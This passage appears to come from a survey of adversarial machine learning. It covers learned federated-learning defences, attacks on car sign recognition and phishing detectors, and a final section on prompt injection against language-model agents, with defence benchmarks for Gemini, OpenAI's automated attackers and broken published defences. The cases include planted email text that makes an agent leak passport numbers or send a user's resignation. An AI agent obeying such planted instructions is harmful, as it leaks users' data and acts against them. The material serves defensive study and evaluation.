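Krum, the median and FLTrust combine clients' updates by a fixed formula throughout training. In two other defences, the server learns part of the formula from rewards. GAAvernor learns how much weight to give each client. The meta-Stackelberg defence learns how strictly to limit and trim the updates, first in a simulation and then during real training. Both rely on a small set of trusted data, as FLTrust does, so FLTrust is the most useful comparison.

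### How GAAvernor sets the weights

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian's GAAvernor*, put a reinforcement-learning agent on the server. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state, which consists of the shared parameters θ, the gradient Vᵢ from every client i, and the model's loss f(θ) on a few validation examples.
2. Its action is to give each client a weight αᵢ. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.
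3. The server moves the parameters to θ′ = θ − λ(α₁V₁ + … + αₙVₙ), where λ is the learning rate.
4. The reward is f(θ) − f(θ′), the fall in validation loss.

Suppose the model has one parameter, θ = 2, the validation loss is θ²/2 and λ is 0.1. An honest client sends 2 and a malicious one sends −6. With equal weights, the parameter moves to 2.2 and the reward is −0.42. With weights of 0.9 for the honest client and 0.1 for the malicious one, it moves to 1.88 and the reward is 0.23.

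A small neural network chooses the weights from the state and the previous weights. Every five rounds, the server adjusts this network to increase the total reward, with each round's reward counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. PPO and REINFORCE have to try actions and see what reward they bring, but here the server can calculate how the reward depends on each weight:

rate at which the reward rises with αᵢ = λ · ∇f(θ′) · Vᵢ

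In the example with equal weights, this is 0.44 for the honest client and −1.32 for the malicious one. A client therefore gains weight if its gradient points roughly the same way as the gradient on the validation examples.

FLTrust's trust score measures almost the same thing, but FLTrust uses it immediately, without training an agent. ByGARS++, which Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020) introduced in *ByGARS*, also scores clients using trusted data on the server, and adds only one inner product per round to the computation that ordinary training requires. GAAvernor might do better because it considers earlier weights and effects over five rounds. Pan and colleagues describe a simpler rule, Zeno, as a special case of GAAvernor that ranks clients only by the fall in loss in the current round. They did not test it, so their results don't show whether looking further ahead helps.

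### Tests with a malicious majority

Pan and colleagues tested GAAvernor on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Yelp restaurant reviews and descriptions of medical treatments. They used ten clients for Yelp and 50 for each of the other datasets. For the two text datasets, the server had fewer than ten validation examples, which came from a different region than most of the clients' data.

When 20% of clients were malicious, GAAvernor and the older rules all worked. When half were malicious, GAAvernor's accuracy on Yelp stayed above 80%, compared with 84.5% without an attack, while Krum and the geometric median did no better than guessing. The results were similar with 70% malicious, and Pan and colleagues report that GAAvernor sometimes worked with 90%.

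The weights also identified the attackers. With 35 malicious clients out of 50 on MNIST, 99.9% of the 35 lowest weights belonged to malicious clients. When a method based on distances between gradients picked 35 clients as malicious, only 57% of them were. This was worse than the 70% expected from random guessing, because the malicious majority made the honest clients look like outliers.

These tests were not very demanding. None of the rules in the comparison used trusted data, and none can be expected to work once half the clients are malicious. The main attack was also crude, because every malicious client sent a gradient with nearly all its entries close to 0.5. For the medical model, which has 33,130 parameters, such a gradient has a length of about 91, while honest clients' gradients averaged about 0.36. A server with trusted data could probably remove all the malicious gradients by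 discarding any far longer than its own.

In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, every client had a copy of the whole training set, so the agent could have ignored all but one honest client and still produced an accurate model. In a real federation, ignoring honest clients means the model doesn't learn from their data.

### Attackers who know about the agent

An attacker might behave well at first so that the agent gives its updates more weight. Pan and colleagues tested this by having 70% of clients send honest gradients for 1,000 rounds before they attacked, and accuracy did not drop when the attack began. This makes sense if the agent responds to current gradients rather than a client's record. But the published algorithm trains the shared model from scratch five times while keeping the same agent, so the agent may have encountered the attack in an earlier run. Pan and colleagues don't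 say which run the results come from.

Malicious clients might also switch at random between honest and harmful behaviour. Accuracy on MNIST was about 90% with either tactic, compared with 96.4% without an attack. In one run with random switching, both the accuracy and the weights fluctuated, apparently because honest and malicious gradients received similar rewards. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem could weaken GAAvernor against attacks on chosen inputs, such as backdoors.

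Attackers can also try to manipulate the reward. In another test, they knew where the validation examples came from, but not which ones the server had chosen. They sent gradients in the direction

∇(loss on similar validation data − 10 × loss on their own training data)

The first term is meant to make the agent give the update more weight, and the second to damage the model. Accuracy fell only to about 82% on Yelp, and to about 65% on the medical data, where it was 73.1% without an attack. But the factor of 10 makes the attack easy to detect. If both datasets gave the same gradient u, the attacker would send u − 10u = −9u, which would also raise the validation loss. A smaller factor would do less damage per round, but the agent might give the update more weight. The paper doesn't report testing a smaller factor.

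Pan and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the exact validation examples could make the agent trust malicious clients completely. They consider this unlikely because the server chooses the examples at random and keeps them secret.

### The meta-Stackelberg defence

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Meta-learning trains a policy so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, combine the two in a defence that first appeared in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023). The server commits to a starting policy and a way of adapting it, and chooses them to maximise

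average over attack types of J(θ + ηg, φ*)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and g for the gradient of the reward, estimated from some rounds played against the attack. The step size is η, φ* is the attacker's best response to the adapted policy, and J is the defender's total reward. The starting policy therefore only has to work well after it has adapted to an attack.

This policy's state is the last two hidden layers of the shared model, and its action is three numbers rather than a weight for each client. The first number limits the length of each update, and the second sets how much the trimmed mean removes. The third controls a step that the server applies to a copy of the model to suppress backdoors, either by limiting neurons' outputs or by removing suspicious neurons. The reward is higher when the resulting model has a lower loss.

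Training starts in a simulation:

1. The server uses 100 to 200 trusted images to train a generator, and uses the generated images as data for ten simulated clients.
2. It draws ten attacks from a list.
3. For each attack, it trains a separate copy of the policy. If the attack is itself learned, the attacker trains against that copy too.
4. It replaces the policy with the average of the ten copies, then returns to step 2. It does this 100 times.

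During real training, the server continues to adjust the policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or the first 100 on CIFAR-10.

### Fixed and mixed attacks

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server used ten per round. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned the attacker's label. NeuroClip is the method that limits neurons' outputs.

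| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4%, 10.7% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 70.5%, 10.0% |
| Reversed updates | 68.3%, 10.5% | 66.6%, 9.7% | 68.6%, 6.4% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 70.7%, 9.9% | 70.8%, 10.4% | 71.1%, 3.7% |
| Simple backdoor | 71.5%, 100% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 71.1%, 1.4% |
| Backdoor with split trigger | 70.1%, 80.5% | 66.2%, 99.5% | 67.0%, 28.4% |
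| Reversed updates and simple backdoor | 69.1%, 100% | 68.2%, 2.7% | 69.5%, 0.3% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack and split trigger | 70.1%, 76.2% | 60.3%, 84.2% | 69.3%, 21.4% |

The learned policy beat FLTrust by less than half a percentage point against the two attacks that only lower accuracy, so an operator worried only about such attacks has little reason to choose it. Its clear advantage was against the split-trigger attack, in which each malicious client trains on part of the trigger, but the backdoor still worked on more than a fifth of images.

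The comparison also favours the learned policy, which had 200 trusted images with an even mix of classes, while FLTrust had 100 with an uneven mix. The policy had also trained against each of these attacks in the simulation, though not against the combinations. Li and colleagues report one set of results with fixed random seeds, so small differences could be due to chance. One entry may be a mistake, because FLTrust with NeuroClip has the same two figures, to four decimal places, under the simple backdoor as with no attack.

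### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Fang and colleagues' attack is designed to do as much damage as possible in each round, whereas an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can do less damage now in order to do more later. It observes the shared model and chooses three numbers that shape the malicious updates, and its reward depends on how well the attack works over many rounds. It can practise in its own simulation before the real training begins. Li and colleagues used two attacks of this kind, one to lower accuracy and one to plant a backdoor, both from earlier papers by some of the same researchers.

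On MNIST, a policy trained against learned attackers kept 86.5% accuracy under the first attack, compared with 90.2% for plain averaging with no attack. It did about as well against two adaptive attacks not in its simulation. A policy trained only against fixed attacks adapted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10, so training against learned attackers was useful.

The backdoor attack worked on 99% of MNIST images containing the trigger when the defence was Krum, and on 90% when it was CRFL, which limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. The learned policy reduced the attack's success rate to 21%. However, the split trigger worked slightly more often against the learned policy (22.6%) than against CRFL (21.5%).

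On CIFAR-10, the policy eliminated the learned backdoor when it had trained with the real trigger, the target label and the clients' own data, which no real server would have. When it had trained without the real trigger, the backdoor still worked on nearly half of the images.

These attackers trained against the server's initial policy but did not retrain after it adapted. The tests in Adversarial Markov Games showed that an attacker who learns against the finished policy can do much better.

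### When the simulation is wrong

The starting policy can fail badly without adaptation. Under reversed updates on CIFAR-10, it reached 12.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing, whereas an ordinary trimmed mean reached 65.4%. Adapting a random policy without simulation reached 37.6%. The defence therefore depends on adapting successfully during real training, while the attack is under way.

The defence also depends on the trusted data. On MNIST under the same attack, accuracy was 89.5% with 100 trusted images but 69.0% with 20, which included no examples of two of the digits.

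Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much the policy's performance against a new attack can differ from its average against the simulated ones. The limit depends on how likely the attacks are to produce the same sequence of models and updates. If the new attack always sends different updates from the simulated ones, the limit is at least as large as the highest possible total reward, so it guarantees nothing.

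An attacker could also wait until the policy stops learning. Training on CIFAR-10 lasts 1,000 rounds, so malicious clients could send honest updates for the first 100, while the policy is learning, and attack afterwards. The policy would still respond to changes in the model, but it would not learn from the attack. The paper reports no test of this strategy.

The server has no access to the clients' data, so it has to estimate the reward during real training. The version that handled unknown triggers best does this partly by reconstructing clients' images from their updates and then blurring them. This undermines clients' privacy, one of the main reasons for using federated learning. Attackers may also be able to influence the reward by sending updates from which the server reconstructs misleading images.

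### Learning what to remove

*Towards Robust and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Gao, 2025) proposes a defence against attacks that reconstruct clients' data. The thesis also uses reinforcement learning to decide when to remove a client's influence from a trained model (unlearning). The agent chooses full, partial or no unlearning based on a state that describes the client's contribution, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of removal.

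Gao reports a better balance of robustness, accuracy and efficiency than existing methods achieve. Unlike GAAvernor's weights, this policy can act after a harmful update has entered the model. But unlearning can also help an attacker. The thesis describes poisoned updates that look harmless during training because honest updates mask their effect. These poisoned updates do more damage once the server removes the honest ones.

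## Road-sign recognition and phishing detection in use

Most of the tests so far gave the attacker a classifier and let them set exact pixel values. In a product, the classifier is usually one part of a system with other software, fixed rules and sometimes human reviewers, and an attacker has to get past the whole system. Published attacks on cars that read traffic signs worked less well than laboratory results suggested, but a service that detects phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords) had trouble with pages that anyone with an image editor could make.

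### Traffic signs in commercial cars

An attacker might want to hide a stop sign from a car, change the speed limit it reads, or make it detect a sign that isn't there. Attackers usually print a pattern and stick it on a real sign, or put up a fake sign. The pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so the attacker optimises it over many random variations of the image.

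*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without access to the model's parameters, the attackers altered speed-limit signs in ways that people were less likely to notice, and consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Results from one system don't show how common the weakness is.

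Researchers later tested published attacks on a range of commercial sign-recognition systems, and overall success rates were much lower than expected. Some attacks worked reliably against a particular function of one system but did not transfer well to others. One likely reason for the low success rates is that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign and its location.

Suppose a car takes 30 images of a stop sign as it approaches, and the attack hides the sign in 95% of them. The attack's success rate per image is 95%. But if the car remembers the sign after detecting it once, the attack has to work on all 30 images. If each image is an independent trial, the probability of that is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

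Successive images look so similar that they are not really independent. An attack is more likely to fail over a whole stretch of road than in a single image. If it works at 20 metres but not at 40, and the car can already read the sign at 40, it will fail almost every time.

Memory makes attacks with fake signs easier, because a single false detection is enough for the car to store a sign that doesn't exist. If the car has a 5% chance of mistaking a printed pattern for a speed limit in each image, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 images is 79%. A manufacturer could require several detections in a row before the car stores a sign, but that would make real signs easier to hide. The researchers therefore defined new measures of an attack's success against the whole system, including its memory. Results on these measures contradict some earlier claims about these attacks.

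Manufacturers probably added the memory so that the car retains the speed limit after passing the sign. If so, its protection against hiding attacks is accidental, and an engineer could remove the memory in a software update without realising it mattered for security.

### Pages that confused a phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare a page's appearance with known sites and look for forms. Together, the classifiers score how likely the page is to be phishing.

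Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial detector of this kind makes its decision. If a page is identical to a known page of a real brand, the detector accepts it. Otherwise the outcome depends on the score for the brand it most resembles:

- With a high score, the detector treats the page as phishing, because it imitates the brand.
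- With a low score, the detector treats the page as harmless, because it probably belongs to a company the detector doesn't know.
- With a score in between, the page goes into a queue for human analysts.

A phisher wants a page that looks enough like PayPal's to fool a person, but not enough for detection software to match it to PayPal.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied the detector's results for July 2022, focusing on the 40 sites that phishers imitated most often. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers checked these by eye and stopped after 4,600, when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The pages they discarded differed greatly from the training data for other reasons, such as a company's new logo. The table shows the tricks that phishers used on the 100 pages, sometimes several on one page.

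| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Repeated or overlapping forms and images | 10 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these changes stop software from reading the company's name in the image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. They also far exceed the usual perturbation budgets, so adversarial training at 8/255 would not prepare a classifier for them.

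All 100 pages used simple tricks, but we can't infer from this how often such tricks work, because the sample leaves out pages with blurred logos that the detector either blocked or confidently accepted. Draganovic and colleagues explain that the detector blocked only pages with high scores, so those with uncertain, mid-range scores still reached users. The analysts' decisions help to improve the detector, but they come too late to protect the first visitors.

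Draganovic and colleagues also tested whether visitors would notice phishing pages. They obtained hundreds that had scored in the middle range and showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most of the pages obtained were crude, and participants easily recognised the crude ones they saw. But some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts. The need to deceive visitors limits a phisher, much as the perturbation budget limits an attacker in laboratory experiments.

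In 2025, researchers who tested detectors on real phishing pages found that removing the logo defeated those that identify a brand by its logo. These detectors also made mistakes when real companies changed their logos or page layouts, because the detectors' lists of brands were out of date. Attackers can also delay displaying the logo until the detector has taken its screenshot. In tests of leading detectors, this and similarly easy tricks reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0%.

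A phishing detector that runs on the user's device has to be small and fast, which makes it weaker. One evaluation found that Google's on-device detector caught only 14% of real phishing threats. The missed pages include all those it failed to detect, whether or not the phisher was trying to evade it. Browsers also block pages on lists of known phishing sites, so users have more protection than the 14% suggests, but the lists don't help against new pages.

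### Getting past the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems. To show what the others miss, they describe how Facebook handles spam. A spammer who wants to post an image has to get past four layers:

1. **Automation** checks whether a script or bot is responsible.
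2. **Access** checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. **Activity** looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as acting too fast.
4. **Application** checks the content itself, using the kind of image and text classifiers that most papers attack.

If each layer missed 20% of attacks independently, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would get past all four. But the same attack can evade several layers at once. A spammer who steals an established account and posts slowly by hand might pass the first three layers nearly every time. Only the content classifier would then be likely to stop the spam, and close to 20% of such attacks would succeed.

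The first layer also stops attackers from sending many queries in a short time, which is how the attacks that Blacklight detects usually work. A spammer who gets through and is blocked later generally can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, or ask the user to solve a puzzle or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. OARS needs clear rejections, so it would be much harder to use here.

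Facebook designed the layers to stop abuse, although the first three have little to do with adversarial examples. The confusing responses seem to be partly a side effect of having so many components. The phishing detector also has some accidental protection, because a phisher has to buy the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appears on a blocklist to find out whether it evaded detection. That delay would slow any attack that learns from the detector's outputs.

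Systems with more components also give attackers more targets. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the software that resizes images before classification. The altered image shows something different after resizing, so the system gets the original wrong even though the classifier correctly labels what it receives. Adversarial training of the classifier wouldn't fix this. In another attack, flat images of people made real autonomous cars stop. The cars were following their developers' policy of giving priority to human shapes, so a more accurate sign or object classifier might not help.

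### Expertise in place of queries

Laboratory studies often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by its number of queries. A 2021 contest showed that this measure is incomplete. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to edit the pages' code so that seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the pages looked. The contest ranked teams by successful evasions and then by number of queries.

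Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Testing ten pages on seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five complete tests would take. They needed so few because they knew a great deal about how web pages work. A defence that looks for long series of similar queries would have had little to detect.

The winners used few queries, but their attack took a long time. The team of two made its first submission only on day 31 and finished on day 42, whereas the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as an eightfold difference in time, but their own figures give 84 person-days against 12, which is sevenfold, and nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked. Still, queries, which cost a few dollars or less in many of the Blacklight tests, may be a small part of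 an attack's total cost.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. This is a vendor's prediction, and it doesn't cover an attacker who needs to get only one file past the detector.

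### Evasions that nobody records

In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may be rare, but successful ones also tend to go unrecorded, because the detector raises no alarm and a victim who later reports a stolen password may not know that a classifier was involved.

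The phishing logs have the same problem. A gradient attack would try to push the detector's score as low as possible, and pages with low scores never reach the analysts. Suppose phishers make 1,000 pages with simple tricks and 50 with a gradient attack, and the detector scores them as follows:

| Method | High score, blocked | Middle score, sent to analysts | Low score, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
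| Simple tricks | 850 | 100 | 50 |
| Gradient attack | 0 | 2 | 48 |

In this invented example, analysts would see 102 pages and conclude that gradient attacks account for 2% of evasions, but among the pages the detector accepted, gradient attacks would account for 49%. Analysts can't rule out a similar gap from a queue of uncertain pages. Selecting pages by eye adds to the problem, because a page with a very small perturbation may look like any other phishing page.

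Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made the 100 pages in their sample. Their economic argument is more convincing than the sample. If blurring a logo works, a phisher has no reason to spend money on anything more complicated. But this holds only while the simple tricks work, so an operator who blocks them should expect some attackers to try harder.

Attackers can also search for weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The study's main attack uses gradients to find the bytes that matter most, and trying many more candidates at each step improves it only slightly. An attacker who shows no sign of using gradients therefore wasn't necessarily guessing blindly.

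Other researchers have used the lack of incidents as an argument against defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that detect intruders from network traffic. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the absence of concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients, and argues that most defences against such attacks add too little to justify the resources they need. Its stronger reasons are that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and many changes to network traffic are impossible because measurements of the traffic depend on one another. These obstacles would exist whatever the incident data showed, although an attacker could still develop an attack on a substitute model.

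User reports can reveal some of the attacks that a detector misses, but only those that somebody notices, so the well-made pages that deceived most of Draganovic and colleagues' participants are the least likely to be reported. An operator could instead have analysts check a random sample of accepted pages, but attacks are rare. If one accepted page in 10,000 is phishing, the analysts would have to check about 10,000 pages to find one.

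## Prompt injection against language-model agents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single text, called the prompt, and does not reliably distinguish between them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read for someone else. If the model follows them, it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. This matters most for agents, the subject of NIST's November 2026 draft, because they can send messages, change files and spend money. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the model supplies the malicious text. Jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safety rules, are one kind of direct injection.

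### An adversarial example without a budget

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, trace the weakness back to adversarial examples. In both cases the attacker searches for an input that makes a trained model do what the attacker wants. Write u for the user's request, d for private data in the conversation and t for the planted text. The attacker looks for the t that maximises

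average over u and d of S(M(u, d, t))

where M gives the model's output, and S is 1 if that output contains the attacker's chosen action and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker knows neither the conversation nor the private data in advance, so the same text has to work on many users.

The formula contains no ε because a stranger's email can contain any text, whereas the altered pictures in the image tests had to stay within 8/255 of the originals. The email doesn't even have to look innocent to a person, since the user may ask the agent for a summary and never open it. Adversarial training on images searches a defined set of changes, but here the search would have to cover everything that someone could write.

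Text makes the attacker's search harder because words are discrete, so a gradient cannot guide small steps from one to another. Shi and colleagues also found that the probability the model gave to the harmful action poorly predicted whether an attack would succeed. No equivalent of PGD works reliably on text, so a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language-model agent than for an image classifier.

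### Google's tests of Gemini

In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains the planted text. Earlier in the conversation, the user has mentioned a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The attack succeeds only if Gemini passes this information to the attacker through a valid function call, which is a command that other software carries out. Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario. The attacker used some of them to develop the planted text, and the researchers measured the success rate on 500 others.

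Tests of prompt injection against Gemini 2.0 used three main attacks. In Actor-Critic and TAP, a language model writes and revises ordinary prose, while Beam Search adds random strings. With no defence in place, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario, and developing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10. The tests covered the model alone, without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

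The table compares eight defences in the calendar scenario, where the attacker wanted the passport number. Each figure is the success rate of the best of the three attacks. The attacker developed the fixed attacks against the undefended model and the adaptive ones against the model with the defence in place.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Explains prompt injection to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
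| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has happened | 44.2% | 66.2% |
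| Retrieved-data classifier | Shows another model the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Shows another model the user's request and the response only | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one against two defences, the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect that a problem like obfuscated gradients misled the adaptive search. An attacker who knows the defence can still use a fixed attack, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one. By that measure, six of the eight defences let through about two thirds of attacks or more.

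The user-instruction classifier probably did best because its input never includes the attacker's text. If the user asked for a summary and the model tries to write a passport number into a calendar event, the mismatch is obvious. It would be much less obvious if the user had asked the agent to reply to an email and the attack changed only the content of the reply. Shi and colleagues expect both the classifiers and the Warning defence to do worse against more complex attacks, because their tests involved a single extra function call. The Warning defence also interferes when a user wants the agent to give a passport number to an airline.

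In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, the retrieved-data classifier wrongly flagged 31% of harmless cases with the Pro model and 82% with the smaller Flash model. The harmless emails were spam, which may have made false alarms more likely. With Spotlighting on Gemini 1.5 Flash, no fixed attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. That test used the email scenario, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75.2% in the table, but Shi and colleagues warn that results often reversed between model versions. An operator who upgrades the model therefore has to test the defences again.

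### What adversarial fine-tuning gained

Google next trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Shi and colleagues used the three attacks to produce a few effective texts and had a model expand them into many thousands of variants. They paired each variant with a response that ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

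The table shows success rates for adaptive attacks that aimed to steal a passport number, first on Gemini 2.0 and then on Gemini 2.5.

| Attack | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of about 47 percentage points. This average overstates the model's robustness, because an attacker can choose TAP. Against TAP, fine-tuning roughly halved the success rate for the function in the training data and barely changed it for the other function.

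A fixed test would have hidden this. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

Adding the Warning defence, a short instruction in the prompt, to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same defence, TAP's success rate on the earlier Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this test came from the instruction.

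Fine-tuning did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on a public chatbot leaderboard, level with other leading models, and Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training need not make a model worse. But Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, so measuring the training's effect on general abilities would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that never had it.

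### OpenAI's trained attacker

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to look for attacks on it:

1. A language model, the attacker, proposes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
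3. The attacker revises its proposal and tries again, several times if necessary, before it commits to a final version.
4. Training reinforces whatever led to successful attacks.
5. OpenAI trains the agent on the new attacks, starting with those it currently falls for, and uses them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because a harmful task can take many steps, and it is only clear at the end whether the attack worked. OpenAI's automated attacker also has access to the agent's full reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders, so it may find weaknesses before they do.

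OpenAI's December 2025 account contains very little measurement. It documents one exploit, in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says it had given all Atlas users a newly trained agent, but it reports no success rate for the attacker and none for the agent before or after the training. It also gives no supporting figures for its claims that the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, that the attacker found strategies human testers had missed, and that the process makes the agent more robust. These claims are plausible, but readers can't check them. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

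In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a later attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside the models it was attacking, so both sides kept improving, much as in Adversarial Markov Games. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

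These results are good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but this evidence about the defence is harder to interpret because OpenAI had been training its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. A model can learn to resist one attacker and still be vulnerable to another, as the AMG defender was to OARS.

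*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over. An automated attacker is rewarded for success, so it may keep repeating what works unless its designers also reward variety.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

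Tramèr and Carlini, who had helped to break thirteen image defences in 2020, took part in a similar study of language models with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used reinforcement learning, gradients and a search in which a language model rewrote promising attacks. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the highest success rate they report for an automated attack.

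| Defence | Type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run of the model | 95% |
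| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The defences faced different tests, so the table can't rank them. RPO and Circuit Breakers are also defences against jailbreaks, not injections.

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that only 2% of injections in a standard set succeeded against it. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence works, and 95% with full information.

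On a selected set of scenarios, the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted if any one contestant succeeded, so this shows that the weaknesses exist, not that a typical attacker would find them. Nasr and colleagues also allowed large amounts of computation and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they block unsophisticated attacks.

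Combining detectors gave limited extra protection, since attacks got past several at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a small test of the author's own software. An adaptive attack cut the number of injections one detector caught from 19 of 20 to none. A second detector's count also fell to zero, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. The attacker had adapted only to the first detector, so the test doesn't show how the full set would do against someone trying to evade all of it.

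### Results from 2026, by number of attempts

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. These figures mean little without the number of attempts, because an attacker whose first email fails can easily send another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on the Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate is lower, evidently because some targets resist repeated attempts much better than others.

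The success of an attack also depends on the agent's task and safeguards. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

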